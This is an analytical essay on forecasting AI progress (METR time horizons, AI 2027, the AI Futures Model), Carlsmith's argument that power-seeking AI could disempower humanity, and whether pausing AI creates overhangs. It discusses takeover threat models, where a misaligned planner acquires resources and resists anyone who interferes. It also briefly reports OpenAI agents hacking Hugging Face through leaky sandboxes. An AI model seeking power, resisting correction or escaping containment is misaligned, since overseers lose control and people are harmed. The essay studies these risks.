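Aschenbrenner's compute trend has held up reasonably well. If training compute grew by half an order of magnitude a year from GPT-4's level of about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, it would reach roughly 10^27 FLOP in 2026. One speculative outside estimate, inferred from Anthropic's total supply of chips, puts Mythos Preview at about that level. The conversion from compute to school ages is much weaker, since no scaling law describes it. Unhobbling can't be measured in factors of ten, so forecasters have to judge how much it adds, and one form of it, reasoning training, produced some of the largest recent gains.

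### Measuring the length of tasks

In March 2025, METR gave forecasters a more direct measure to extrapolate. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and runs AI models on the same tasks. It then fits a curve showing how a model's chance of success falls as the tasks take people longer. The task length at which the curve crosses 50% is the model's time horizon. A model with a one-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person an hour, however long the model takes.

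METR first found that horizons had doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2024. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues estimated in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the doubling time was about 3.6 months and that public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours. Reaching a working month, about 167 hours, would take another 2.6 doublings. That would take nine or ten months at the newer pace and a year and a half at the older one. Both forecasts can be made without knowing how much compute the model will use.

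METR's measure uses tasks with answers that someone can check, while much real work has vague goals and no marking scheme. The results also depend on the success rate chosen, and an employer would rarely accept a worker who fails half the time. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) therefore used 80% reliability on month-long tasks as the point at which automation might start to speed up AI research substantially. With a doubling time of 170 days, that point was four years away. The author had little confidence in extending the trend that far, partly because growth in compute would probably slow towards the end of the period.

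*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, combined both kinds of forecast. Its fictional leading company builds data centres for a training run of 10^28 FLOP, and the date of its first superhuman coder is based partly on METR's trend. Full automation of coding then leads to superintelligence in 2027. *Introducing AI 2027* (2025), however, explains that Kokotajlo's median had already moved to 2028, that other members of the team had later medians, and that readers might think of the scenario as about the 80th percentile for speed.

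The AI 2027 scenario included enough numbers to be checked. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that progress was at about 65% of the predicted pace, and they later raised the estimate to about 75%. An event that the scenario places in January 2027, 21 months after publication, would take 32 months at 65% of the pace and 28 months at 75%. The start of the takeoff would move to late 2027 or mid-2027, respectively.

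The individual results varied widely around the average. OpenAI's revenue was about $20 billion a year, slightly above the forecast of $18 billion. The best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, was 74.5% in mid-2025, while the scenario had predicted 85%. Time horizons grew at the pace predicted by one version of the original model, but at only 66% of the pace of the published curve, which contained an error. The speed-up of AI research was far behind the prediction, mainly because the forecasters had overestimated how much AI was helping at the start. The forecasters also graded their own predictions, and averaging the results differently would have given 75% or 84%.

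Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated in February 2026, with very wide uncertainty, that no leading company had trained a model with substantially more compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released a year earlier. Total compute was still growing about as predicted, and time horizons and revenue had kept rising, so the size of the largest training run was a poor guide to the pace of progress that year.

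### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, released a new forecasting model in December 2025 and has revised its forecasts repeatedly since. The model simulates the growth of effective compute, including AI's contribution to its own development. One of its main milestones is the Automated Coder, the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The forecasts assume that companies develop AI as fast as the technology allows.

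| Forecast | Main new evidence | Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Starting point | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Faster growth in time horizons | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Coding speed-ups and revenue | November 2027 | January 2030 |

In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) attributed the April change largely to METR's data. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. Impressed by Claude Opus 4.6, he also lowered the horizon that an Automated Coder would need, at 80% reliability, from three years to one. On a steady trend with a four-month doubling time, that second change alone brings the date forward by about six months. Nobody knows what horizon is enough, so the forecast still depends heavily on judgement even when the trend is well measured.

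That weakness led Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in August's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, to prefer a different quantity, coding uplift, which is the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. An uplift of 1 means AI makes no difference, so they assumed that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo put the current uplift at 2, the doubling time at five months, and the uplift at the Automated Coder milestone at 20. Uplift minus 1 must then rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months, and puts the milestone in May 2028.

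The starting figure is uncertain. Anthropic's staff survey in April 2026 gave an average uplift of 4, whereas a METR study had found only 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thought was too low because enthusiastic AI users were less willing to take part. In May, METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and cited its own research showing that people answer such questions poorly. With an uplift of 4 and a doubling time of 3.5 months, the wait would fall from 21 months to about nine.

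Kokotajlo got similar dates from time horizons, uplift and revenue, which encouraged the forecasters. But he had set the inputs to all three methods himself, and according to one footnote, existing views might have influenced the choices. The other authors' ranges were also wide. Lifland gave a 10% chance of an Automated Coder by June 2027 and a 10% chance that it would come after October 2070.

### METR's estimate of Anthropic's acceleration

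In November 2026 the forecasters changed their minds again, mostly because of one investigation. METR staff spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing and the use of AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was published with many redactions. METR disclosed that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence it found most informative, saying that the evidence could help competitors.

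METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI were rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI's contribution to research explained perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

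Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explained why doubling the growth rate of effective compute is a bigger change than it sounds. Cotra now works at METR but took no part in the assessment. If physical compute grows fourfold a year and efficiency threefold, better methods supply 44% of the growth in effective compute, measured in logarithms. If physical compute keeps growing at the same rate, methods have to improve about 3.3 times as fast to double the total growth rate. Cotra made slightly different assumptions and used a range of 2 to 3 times.

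Research also needs compute for experiments as well as people. In the simple economic model Cotra used, the rate of discovery is proportional to

√(research labour × experiment compute)

If the compute available for experiments stays the same, making two to three times as many discoveries requires four to nine times as much labour. Cotra guessed that the labour multiple required today is around ten, because researchers use up the easier ideas faster when they speed up. Anthropic's staff informally reported a figure of about twelve. Cotra wrote that if faster research keeps making AI better at research, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

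Output data support the same conclusion, though less strongly. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated from this that coding agents had more than doubled how much researchers got done. The result assumes that the code is as good and as concise as it used to be, and some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the result.

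The evidence that Anthropic sped up is good, but the cause is harder to establish. METR's multiple falls from 1.9 to 1.4 when all developers are included, and METR acknowledges that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low. METR also thinks factors other than AI contributed to the acceleration in late 2025. If nostalgebraist is right that Anthropic adopted large-scale reasoning training later than OpenAI, part of that jump was a one-time gain. METR concluded that AI was responsible for most of the continuing speed-up, but outsiders cannot examine the evidence it saw.

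The forecasts depend heavily on that judgement. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used METR's figures to estimate a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI alone, roughly the result of crediting AI with 80% of a 90% increase. On this measure, actual progress was five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario, after months of running behind it on most other measures. Less than three months earlier, their model had put the chance of such a speed-up below 4%, even with Kokotajlo's settings.

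The forecasters all now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher to arrive in 2027 if nobody slows development. This milestone is harder than the Automated Coder and is reached roughly when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. The forecasters also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

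Their methods gave a range of dates for the Superhuman AI Researcher:

- Extending recent progress in research judgement, without further acceleration: July or September 2027.
- Extending the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI can do: late 2027.
- Extending the uplift that staff report: mid-2028.
- Keeping only runs of the AI Futures Model with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026: a median of February 2027.

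The last method may be the least reliable because, when a model gave an outcome less than a 4% chance, the few runs that match it tend to have extreme settings, and something outside the model may explain the outcome instead. The median moved later when the runs also had to match a smaller speed-up of 1.2 in May. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, adds that METR saw no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would stop the acceleration. That supports an early date, but a bottleneck could still appear as research speeds up further. Even an accurate date for automated research would not give the date of the upheaval that Cotra set out to forecast, because human and organisational change may set the pace of AI's effects, as Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argue.

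### What newer forecasts still take from scaling

| Forecast | What it extends into the future | How training compute enters |
|---|---|---|
| Bio anchors | Affordable effective compute | Sets the date |
| Davidson's model | Effective compute, with feedback from AI research | Sets the date |
| *Situational Awareness* | Orders of magnitude, plus unhobbling | Supplies one of three kinds of gain |
| Time horizons | Length of tasks that models complete | Only through the past trend |
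| AI Futures Model | Effective compute, matched to horizons, uplift or revenue | Drives part of the growth |
| November 2026 extrapolations | Research ability and speed-up | Mostly through the past trend |

Forecasts now hardly depend on the claim about loss. Forecasters can extrapolate time horizons without knowing whether prediction error fell smoothly, and METR's trend continued through the years in which the loss of OpenAI's models barely changed. They also use measured ability in place of much of the old argument from loss to capability. But they now have to assume that success on software tasks carries over to research, where goals are less clear.

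The AI Futures Model keeps a version of the capability claim by assuming that each tenfold increase in effective compute adds the same number of points to the Epoch Capabilities Index. The authors admit that treating training compute as one number that determines capability "seems increasingly fraught". A company can now use compute for pretraining, reinforcement learning or longer reasoning, and the same amount of compute does not improve capability equally in each.

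Extrapolating from time horizons also assumes continued growth, though less obviously. Companies produced the past trend while their compute was growing several-fold a year, so extending it assumes that compute will keep growing that fast or that something else will make up for slower growth. Slower growth can delay the forecast, as Lifland and Kokotajlo showed when they graded *AI 2027*. At 65% of the scenario's pace, the takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. When they included slower growth in training compute and the human workforce, the range moved to mid-2028 to mid-2030.

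The claim about compute now concerns experiments as much as training. In Cotra's formula, AI labour cannot completely replace experiment compute. The two count equally, so a tenfold cut in experiment compute would cancel a tenfold gain in research labour. If AI labour could replace experiment compute completely, a company with good AI researchers could keep accelerating on the chips it already had.

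## Whether the case for AI catastrophe depends on scaling

Forecasts of when AI will automate research do not address whether people could keep control of it afterwards. The fear that they could not rests on a separate argument, which is older than large language models. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith broke this argument into six premises and judged each one assuming the earlier ones were true.

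The premises concern what he calls APS systems. These systems have advanced skills, meaning they beat the best humans at work that brings real power, such as research, hacking or persuasion. They make and carry out plans. They are also strategically aware, meaning they understand how gaining power over people would affect those plans.

| Premise | Meaning | Scaling claims required |
|---|---|---|
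| Feasibility | By 2070, developers can build APS systems at an affordable cost | None without a date; all four if compute sets the date |
| Incentives | Developers have strong reasons to build and deploy them | None |
| Difficulty | Safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive | None |
| Power-seeking | Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and do over $1 trillion of damage | None |
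| Failed correction | The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | None; the compute claim makes this less likely |
| Catastrophe | That loss destroys humanity's long-term potential | None |

Carlsmith put the overall risk at about 5% by 2070 and the feasibility premise at 65%, which implies about 8% for the other five premises combined. Complete confidence in scaling could therefore have raised his estimate only to about 8%, while losing that confidence could have lowered it to near zero for that date. In May 2022 he raised the estimate to more than 10%. Greater confidence in feasibility cannot alone explain a rise that large, so he must also have come to think the rest of the argument more likely.

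### Where scaling enters the argument

The feasibility premise depends on scaling mainly because Carlsmith gave it a date. His 65% estimate drew partly on Cotra's bio anchors model, which put the chance of transformative AI by 2070 above 65%. But he also cited a 2017 survey of experts, done three years before GPT-3, about whether machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2066. The median probability was over 30% or over 50%, depending on the wording. Carlsmith wrote that the main arguments do not need any particular date. Without one, the premise requires only that machines can eventually do what brains do.

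The incentive to build APS systems depends on whether planning and strategic awareness are useful. Carlsmith expected them to be, since running a company or a research programme means choosing actions by their likely results. He also described how a company might automate a chief executive's planning with separate systems, using one to predict earnings, another to propose plans and a third to predict whether human judges would find a plan legal and ethical. None of these would pursue profit by itself, though together they would still act as a planner. Carlsmith wrote that he would find it a substantial source of comfort if APS systems turned out not to be uniquely useful. Companies now sell language models as agents that carry out long tasks, which supports his expectation about planning but is weaker evidence about strategic awareness.

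The difficulty premise concerns behaviour that is competent but unintended. Carlsmith compares it to an employee who steals from the company, rather than one who gives a bad presentation. This difficulty leads to power-seeking because money, computers and influence help with almost any goal, so a capable planner whose goal is slightly wrong has a reason to acquire them and to resist anyone who interferes. That resistance separates the worry from industrial accidents such as nuclear contamination, which does not work against the people cleaning it up.

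Scaling supports these two premises only indirectly. Training a model to predict internet text gives it a broad picture of the world, and Carlsmith thought such training was a poor way to limit what a system understands about its own position. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023), which adapts his premises, lists a related precondition that some systems will know that they are AI and whether they are in training or in use. If the capability claim holds, models may gain that knowledge without developers intending it. Any other method that produced the same knowledge would support the argument just as well.

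The scaling hypothesis, if true, partly weakens the premise that correction will fail. If compute determines who leads, dangerous systems will come from a few companies with large data centres, and weaker models will probably reveal problems before stronger ones exist. Automated research could still shorten the time between the two. But if a small group could build an APS system on cheap hardware, everyone else would have fewer chances to notice and respond.

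### The argument before and after language models

Carlsmith names Yudkowsky's writing from 2008 and Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) among the earlier versions of the argument. Bostrom did not assume that large neural networks would lead to superintelligence, and considered other routes, such as copying a human brain into software. He argued that machines had plenty of room to surpass the brain. Neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, while a computer chip can run at two billion cycles a second, about ten million times faster.

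Bostrom also gave a rough formula for how fast an AI would improve:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort that people or machines put into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Under the scaling laws, recalcitrance is high, since small falls in loss take large increases in compute. People who expect language models to produce a sudden jump therefore have to expect the effort to grow faster than the difficulty, which automated research might achieve.

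Yudkowsky's early scenario had little in common with today's industry. Steven Byrnes's *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) describes it as a small team using very little compute to build a system that improves itself from unimpressive to superintelligent within days, weeks or perhaps months. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano has since cited Yudkowsky's expectation of a small team as a reason to doubt his judgement. Yudkowsky's warning has changed less than his view of how superintelligence would be built. In a blog post on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Scott Aaronson notes that Yudkowsky has spent decades warning that an AI could surpass people and kill everyone in pursuit of some strange goal.

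Scaling gave people who already worried about AI catastrophe a reason to expect it soon and a known way it could come about. *The Problem*, an introduction from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, argues that recent machine learning seems to have brought human-level AI within reach. Scaling also produced language models that people could see for themselves. According to Byrnes, most people, including most AI experts, ignored the danger until the warnings were about those models.

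The difficulty premise is also more plausible because developers train these models instead of designing them, so nobody can check a model's goals by simply reading its parameters. But this problem comes from machine learning rather than scale. Developers train small networks in the same way, and would face the same problem with any powerful system that learned its abilities.

One part of the old case has weakened. Early warnings often featured an AI that followed an instruction literally, with disastrous results, like a genie granting a careless wish. Language models usually interpret requests with some common sense, and critics now use the genie example to mock the people who once used it as a warning. Byrnes still thinks the example fits the kind of AI he expects to replace language models.

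### Does doubt about language models remove the danger?

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, say the case for AI catastrophe does not depend on scaling. Their book argues that losing control is the default outcome of building superhuman AI, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025). On the book's website, *Could LLMs advance all the way to superintelligence?* explains that they discuss language models because that approach is working now, not because they are sure it is the shortest path to superintelligence. They point out that people once said language models could not reason in long chains, and that researchers then found a way to make them do so. They expect researchers to look for another approach if language models stall.

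That history supports feasibility but provides little evidence about the other premises. A review in Lawfare concludes that the book leaves three questions unsettled: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman system. A failure of scaling would not answer the first two, but it could change the answer to the third by giving people more time.

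The writer Cal Newport takes nearly the opposite view in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, arguing that Anthropic and OpenAI cannot create superintelligent AI. If he is right, a takeover by their systems is not an urgent concern. Better-known sceptics about language models hold more complicated positions.

*A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning, regards large language models as a dead end. His company, AMI Labs, is developing world models, which predict how an action will change physical surroundings. In Seoul in October 2026, he argued that although AI can prove theorems, robots still struggle with chores that many ten-year-olds can do without training, according to *图灵奖得主杨立昆：AI下一阶段突破将来自世界模型* (金融界, 2026).

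LeCun is calm mainly because he expects people to keep control of AI. His doubts about language models don't explain his lack of worry, because a system that predicts the results of its actions is closer to Carlsmith's planner than a plain text predictor is. He opposes calls to slow development and argues that AI will improve gradually across many fields, so no all-powerful system will suddenly appear (박, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*). After OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, in July 2026, he blamed "leaky and horribly designed" sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain the agents. He called such incidents "totally preventable" (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). He may be right about the sandboxes, but better ones will only help for as long as engineers find the holes before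 the agents do, and Carlsmith's premises give reason to doubt that they will.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, wants a pause despite his doubts about scaling. In *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI*, Marcus (2026) puts a low probability on extinction but a high one on "dystopia", through AI-made pathogens, wars started or worsened by disinformation, and attacks on infrastructure. He thinks current models are dangerous because they are unreliable, not because they are too clever. His doubts about scaling therefore change which dangers he considers urgent but remove little of the urgency.

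Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, also accepts that superintelligence will presumably come eventually. He objects to a later step in the argument, saying that machines could not kill everyone because people live all over the world, differ genetically and would fight back. This is a serious objection to predictions of extinction, but it is weaker against Carlsmith, whose catastrophe requires only that people permanently lose power. Some conquered peoples have survived without regaining theirs.

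### A new algorithm on existing hardware

Byrnes also believes that language models will never reach superintelligence, but finds this alarming. He expects researchers to discover a different learning algorithm, closer to the one in the human brain. The brain shows that such an algorithm exists, and he thinks it must be fairly simple because its design fits in the genome. In his view, companies are using huge amounts of compute and engineering to make up for lacking this algorithm.

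He guesses that the new kind of AI could reach human level with a thousandth of the compute used to train language models in 2022. With GPT-4's 2 × 10^25 FLOP as the benchmark, that is 2 × 10^22 FLOP, about a fiftieth of the estimate for a human lifetime in Cotra's model. Ten Nvidia H100 chips, each doing roughly 10^15 FLOP per second, could do that much computation in just over three weeks at full speed. Tens of thousands of groups around the world could afford that.

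Byrnes also expects very little warning. Language models become useful early because they can copy human knowledge, but he compares his hypothetical AI to AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing system, which learned from scratch by playing against itself. Getting such a system to the level of a skilled human is hard, but getting it well past that takes little more work. He therefore puts the gap between an algorithm that seems irrelevant and a superintelligence at zero to two years, and perhaps 30 person-years of research at most. In Bostrom's terms, recalcitrance would be low, so the jump would not need a surge of automated research.

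A reply to the post disputes this. The commenter argues that a crude version of the new algorithm would come first, and that companies would run it on their largest clusters and combine it with language models. On this view, someone would use far more hardware to automate much of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming chip. The commenter also estimates that AlphaZero would need 30 to 300 times more compute to go from skilled to strongly superhuman play, an improvement of about 5.5 standard deviations on the scale of human players. The commenter expects future AI that matches top humans to gain only about 1.2 standard deviations for each tenfold increase in compute. At that rate, the same improvement would take nearly 40,000 times more compute.

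The reply makes the shortest versions of Byrnes's scenario seem less likely, because any company that saw a promising early result would have every reason to try it at scale, but it does not rule out a sudden route. Byrnes has no working example of the algorithm, and his compute estimate depends on disputed judgements about what the brain does. He also expected language models to remain ordinary productivity tools rather than become autonomous researchers, which fits poorly with the speed-up that METR found at Anthropic.

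### If language models stopped improving for ten years

Suppose language models stay at their December 2026 level until the end of 2036, no matter how much companies increase compute, data or training. Chip production and research on other kinds of AI continue.

*New Paradigms Won't Save You*, a 2026 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, argues that a change of method need not cause a long delay. Its rough rule for waiting times is that, if the last breakthrough of a given size came t years ago, the chance of waiting more than s further years for the next one is

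t / (t + s)

The post dates the transformer, the network design behind language models, to nine years ago, so the rule gives a 25% chance of an equally large advance within three years and 53% within ten. For an advance as large as modern deep learning, which the post dates to 2010, the figures are 25% within about five years and 38% within ten. The rule is based on little more than the date of the last breakthrough, and it can't be used to predict whether the next one would be enough for superintelligence. Still, it shows why someone who thinks a new method is necessary should not assume that it is decades away.

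The plateau would affect each view differently.

| View | Long-run probability of catastrophe | Date | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Still very high if anyone builds superintelligence | Later, unless another method works | More time, but perhaps spent studying the wrong kind of AI |
| Newport | Low for current methods | No date from current methods | Not needed for a takeover by current methods |
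| LeCun | Still low | Depends on progress in world models | Long, because progress is gradual |
| Marcus | Extinction still unlikely; other disasters still possible | Superintelligence comes later | Harm from today's models could come at any time |
| Byrnes | Still high | Probably 5 to 25 years from 2025, as before | Two years at most |

If a plateau in scaling cut Carlsmith's probability that advanced AI is feasible by 2070 from 65% to 50%, and his other premises kept their combined probability of 8%, his estimate of the risk would fall from about 5% to just under 4%. Estimates for the near term would have to fall much further, unless they relied on another kind of AI. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at over 10%, which would be hard to defend if language models had stopped improving.

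Extra time could also lower the risk after 2036, if researchers used it to make AI safer. Yudkowsky and Soares's position allows for that, but the benefit would depend on how much people learned from language models about the systems that succeed them. Byrnes thinks they would learn too little and studies the brain instead. If each year in his range of 5 to 25 years is equally likely, there is about a one-in-three chance that the new kind of AI he expects would arrive before the plateau ended. There would also be more chips to run it on.

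For most of the decade, outsiders would have trouble telling whether LeCun or Byrnes was right. Both expect language models to stall while a different approach develops, and Byrnes expects that approach to look like a minor research field until shortly before it becomes dangerous. Early versions of it that did useful work on large clusters would be evidence for gradual progress. If none appeared, that would be reassuring on LeCun's view, but it is also what Byrnes predicts.

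## The overhang argument about pausing AI development

Many people who fear losing control of AI want developers to pause so that researchers have more time to make it safe. Others share the fear but oppose a pause because they expect chips and methods to accumulate during it, and developers to use them all at once when it ends.

Such a stock is an overhang. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang*, from a group that researches how AI may develop, gives the term an older sense, in which enough chips to run many powerful systems already exist when someone works out the software. One powerful system would then quickly become a large number of them. In arguments about a pause, people usually mean the gap between what AI can do during the pause and what it could do if the pause ended. Three kinds of stock can create that gap:

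- Hardware overhang: chips that developers own or could buy, but may not use for larger training runs.
- Algorithmic overhang: better methods that researchers have found but not yet used at full scale.
- Capability overhang: finished models that a company has not released or put to work.

*An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* adds another kind of overhang, which is money that companies could spend on compute but have not. In its simple model, the only way to shrink one overhang is to enlarge another.

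### The argument and a worked example

The hardware version of the argument has three premises:

1. Hardware keeps accumulating during the pause.
2. When the pause ends, developers can use that hardware almost at once, and AI ability jumps.
3. A sudden jump is more dangerous than the same progress spread over several years, because researchers and governments get less time with each new level of ability.

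If all three hold, a pause could leave people less safe than steady progress would.

Suppose governments cap the size of training runs for two years. If usable compute keeps growing fourfold a year, it will be 16 times larger when the cap ends. If the pause cuts growth to 1.4-fold a year because companies buy fewer chips, it will only about double. The table uses the 2020 scaling law to estimate pretraining loss in both cases, then adds the effect of methods that keep tripling efficiency each year.

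| After a two-year cap | Compute grew fourfold a year | Compute grew 1.4-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| Usable compute | 16 times | 2 times |
| Fall in loss from compute alone | 13% | 3% |
| Effective compute with better methods | 144 times | 18 times |
| Fall in loss from both | 22% | 13% |

Even in the first column, AI ends up no further ahead than it would have been without a pause. The danger comes from making two years of progress in the time it takes to train one model. In the second column, slower chip growth removes most of the hardware overhang but leaves the algorithmic one.

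The algorithmic figures are less certain, because some methods help much more at large scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example of a network design that improves efficiency by 10% in a run of 10^20 FLOP and fourfold in a run of 10^25. Researchers limited to small runs might discard such a method, which would shrink the stock of improvements available after a pause. They might also keep it without knowing its value and be surprised by the jump when large runs resume.

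How fast hardware grows during a pause depends on demand from the uses that the pause still allows. A cap on training alone would let companies keep selling their existing models, which requires chips. But research is a large part of demand. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives an illustrative budget in which an AI company uses 64% of its compute to make models more capable and 19% to serve customers. The policy writer Anton Leicht, replying to *Contra Leicht on AI Pauses*, doubts that the industry's present financial and corporate structure would survive a pause. Leicht opposes pausing, but if he is right about the finances, the hardware overhang would be much smaller than the first column suggests.

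### OpenAI's case for arriving early

In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, published in February 2023, OpenAI used the idea to defend building advanced AI soon. The document defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI systems that are generally smarter than humans. It compares four futures, in which AGI arrives soon or late and the takeoff from the first AGI to much more powerful systems is slow or fast. Many people at OpenAI thought the safest combination was an early arrival and a slow takeoff, partly because arriving early would mean "less of a compute overhang".

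The reasoning is that chips will be scarcer and more expensive if AGI comes early. If the first AGI needs nearly all the compute that anyone can afford, its developers must wait for more chips before they can train a much larger successor or run millions of copies. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* adds the necessary premise that time during takeoff is worth more than time beforehand. Otherwise, giving up years now for a slower takeoff later would be a bad trade.

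A commenter on *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond*, a LessWrong discussion of the OpenAI essay, objected that developers in 2023 were not close to their spending limit. The largest training runs have since grown perhaps fiftyfold, which supports the objection. An AGI built in 2023 would therefore have had a lot of room to grow. OpenAI's argument works only if AGI arrives when developers are already using most of the compute they can get.

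A year later, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was in talks to raise up to $7 trillion to make AI chips. Lovely argued in *Sam Altman's Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI's Safety Strategy* that this contradicted the essay, because more chips would enlarge the overhang Altman had warned about. Altman's reply to critics of the plan did not address the contradiction. He told them they could "grind to help secure our collective future" or write Substacks about why it would fail (Daniel, 2024, *Sam Altman's $7 trillion AI chip dream has him rounding on critics*).

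Whether the charge is fair depends on the meaning of overhang. If companies use chips for training as soon as they receive them, no unused stock builds up, so the plan would not necessarily have created the kind of gap that a pause creates. The charge is fair in the older sense of the word, because the more chips exist when someone builds the first AGI, the more copies its developers can run, and OpenAI's argument relied on that number being small.

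### The March 2023 pause letter

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Signatories included Elon Musk and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. The letter quoted OpenAI's remark that developers might at some point need to limit the growth of training compute, and said that point had come. The institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained that other AI research could continue.

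Matthew Barnett, one of the letter's critics, thought this exemption was the problem because researchers would go on improving algorithms and manufacturers would go on making chips while only the large runs stopped. He argued that progress was gradual because no company could suddenly make its training runs, say, a million times larger, and that a long ban might remove that limit. At fourfold growth a year, a millionfold overhang would take about ten years to build up. A six-month pause would only double the available compute, which under the 2020 law lowers loss by about 3%.

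For that reason thezvi, in *On the FLI AI-Risk Open Letter*, considered overhang a reasonable worry about long pauses but not about this one. He expected OpenAI to spend the six months improving GPT-4 and then train a GPT-5 that was almost six months better. The blog Planned Obsolescence pointed out a different way the pause could backfire. Most other companies could not train anything larger than GPT-4 within six months, so they would lose nothing by pausing and could use the time to catch up. OpenAI might then respond with an even larger run than it had planned.

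Barnett's stronger argument was about how a long ban would end. Supporters could promise to lift it slowly, but a war might lead a government to drop it suddenly. As the overhang grew, supporters would also have more reason to extend the ban to avoid a jump in capabilities, and the extension would enlarge the overhang further. In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, he warned that capabilities could rise almost overnight when a pause ended, and that a longer pause would make this worse.

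### Looking for overhangs in other technologies

*Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (AI Impacts, December 2023) describes a search through several hundred graphs of technological progress for past cases of a clear trend, then a pause with an outside cause, then rapid growth back to the old trend as developers used better inputs. Its summary answers "No" to the question of whether there are such examples.

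The land speed record came closest to showing an overhang. Progress stopped in 1939, when the Second World War diverted industry to other work, and did not properly resume until 1963. Engineers had meanwhile developed jet engines for aircraft. Once drivers put them in cars, the record rose very quickly for two years but didn't quite reach the old trend before stalling again. Progress in optical cables did return to trend after a pause, but the delay was technical, since the next generation of cables required three improvements at once.

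Bans produced no clear overhang either. Americans drank less after Prohibition than before it, which doesn't suggest alcohol had suddenly become much cheaper. Advocates of nuclear power think looser regulation could cut construction costs tenfold, but none expect the roughly millionfold drop that would return prices to their 1960s trend.

AI Impacts suggests several reasons. Governments rarely lift a ban completely, and investors and skilled workers leave a field they think has no future. A ban also reduces demand for the technology's inputs. Racing cars were a tiny part of the market for jet engines, so the engines improved whether or not anyone was setting records. AI, however, is one of the main uses of advanced chips.

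A commenter on LessWrong's copy of *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* proposed the Washington Naval Treaty as a counterexample. The treaty limited warships until 1936 while aircraft kept improving, and by the commenter's count the US carrier fleet grew about eightfold during World War II. The AI Impacts researcher looked into the example and found no reliable data on total tonnage. Another commenter pointed out that the United States built so many carriers because it was at war. This explanation weakens the example as evidence about technology, but it fits Barnett's fear that a war would end a ban and release huge resources.

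The search is evidence that an overhang is less likely than its proponents assumed in 2023, but this evidence is weaker than the number of graphs suggests, because people rarely halt a technology while its main input keeps improving. A reader's comment on the AI Impacts blog also points out that most technologies depend on research to advance, whereas AI may depend mainly on compute, which gets cheaper during a pause. The strength of this objection depends on how much compute is in fact what limits AI progress.

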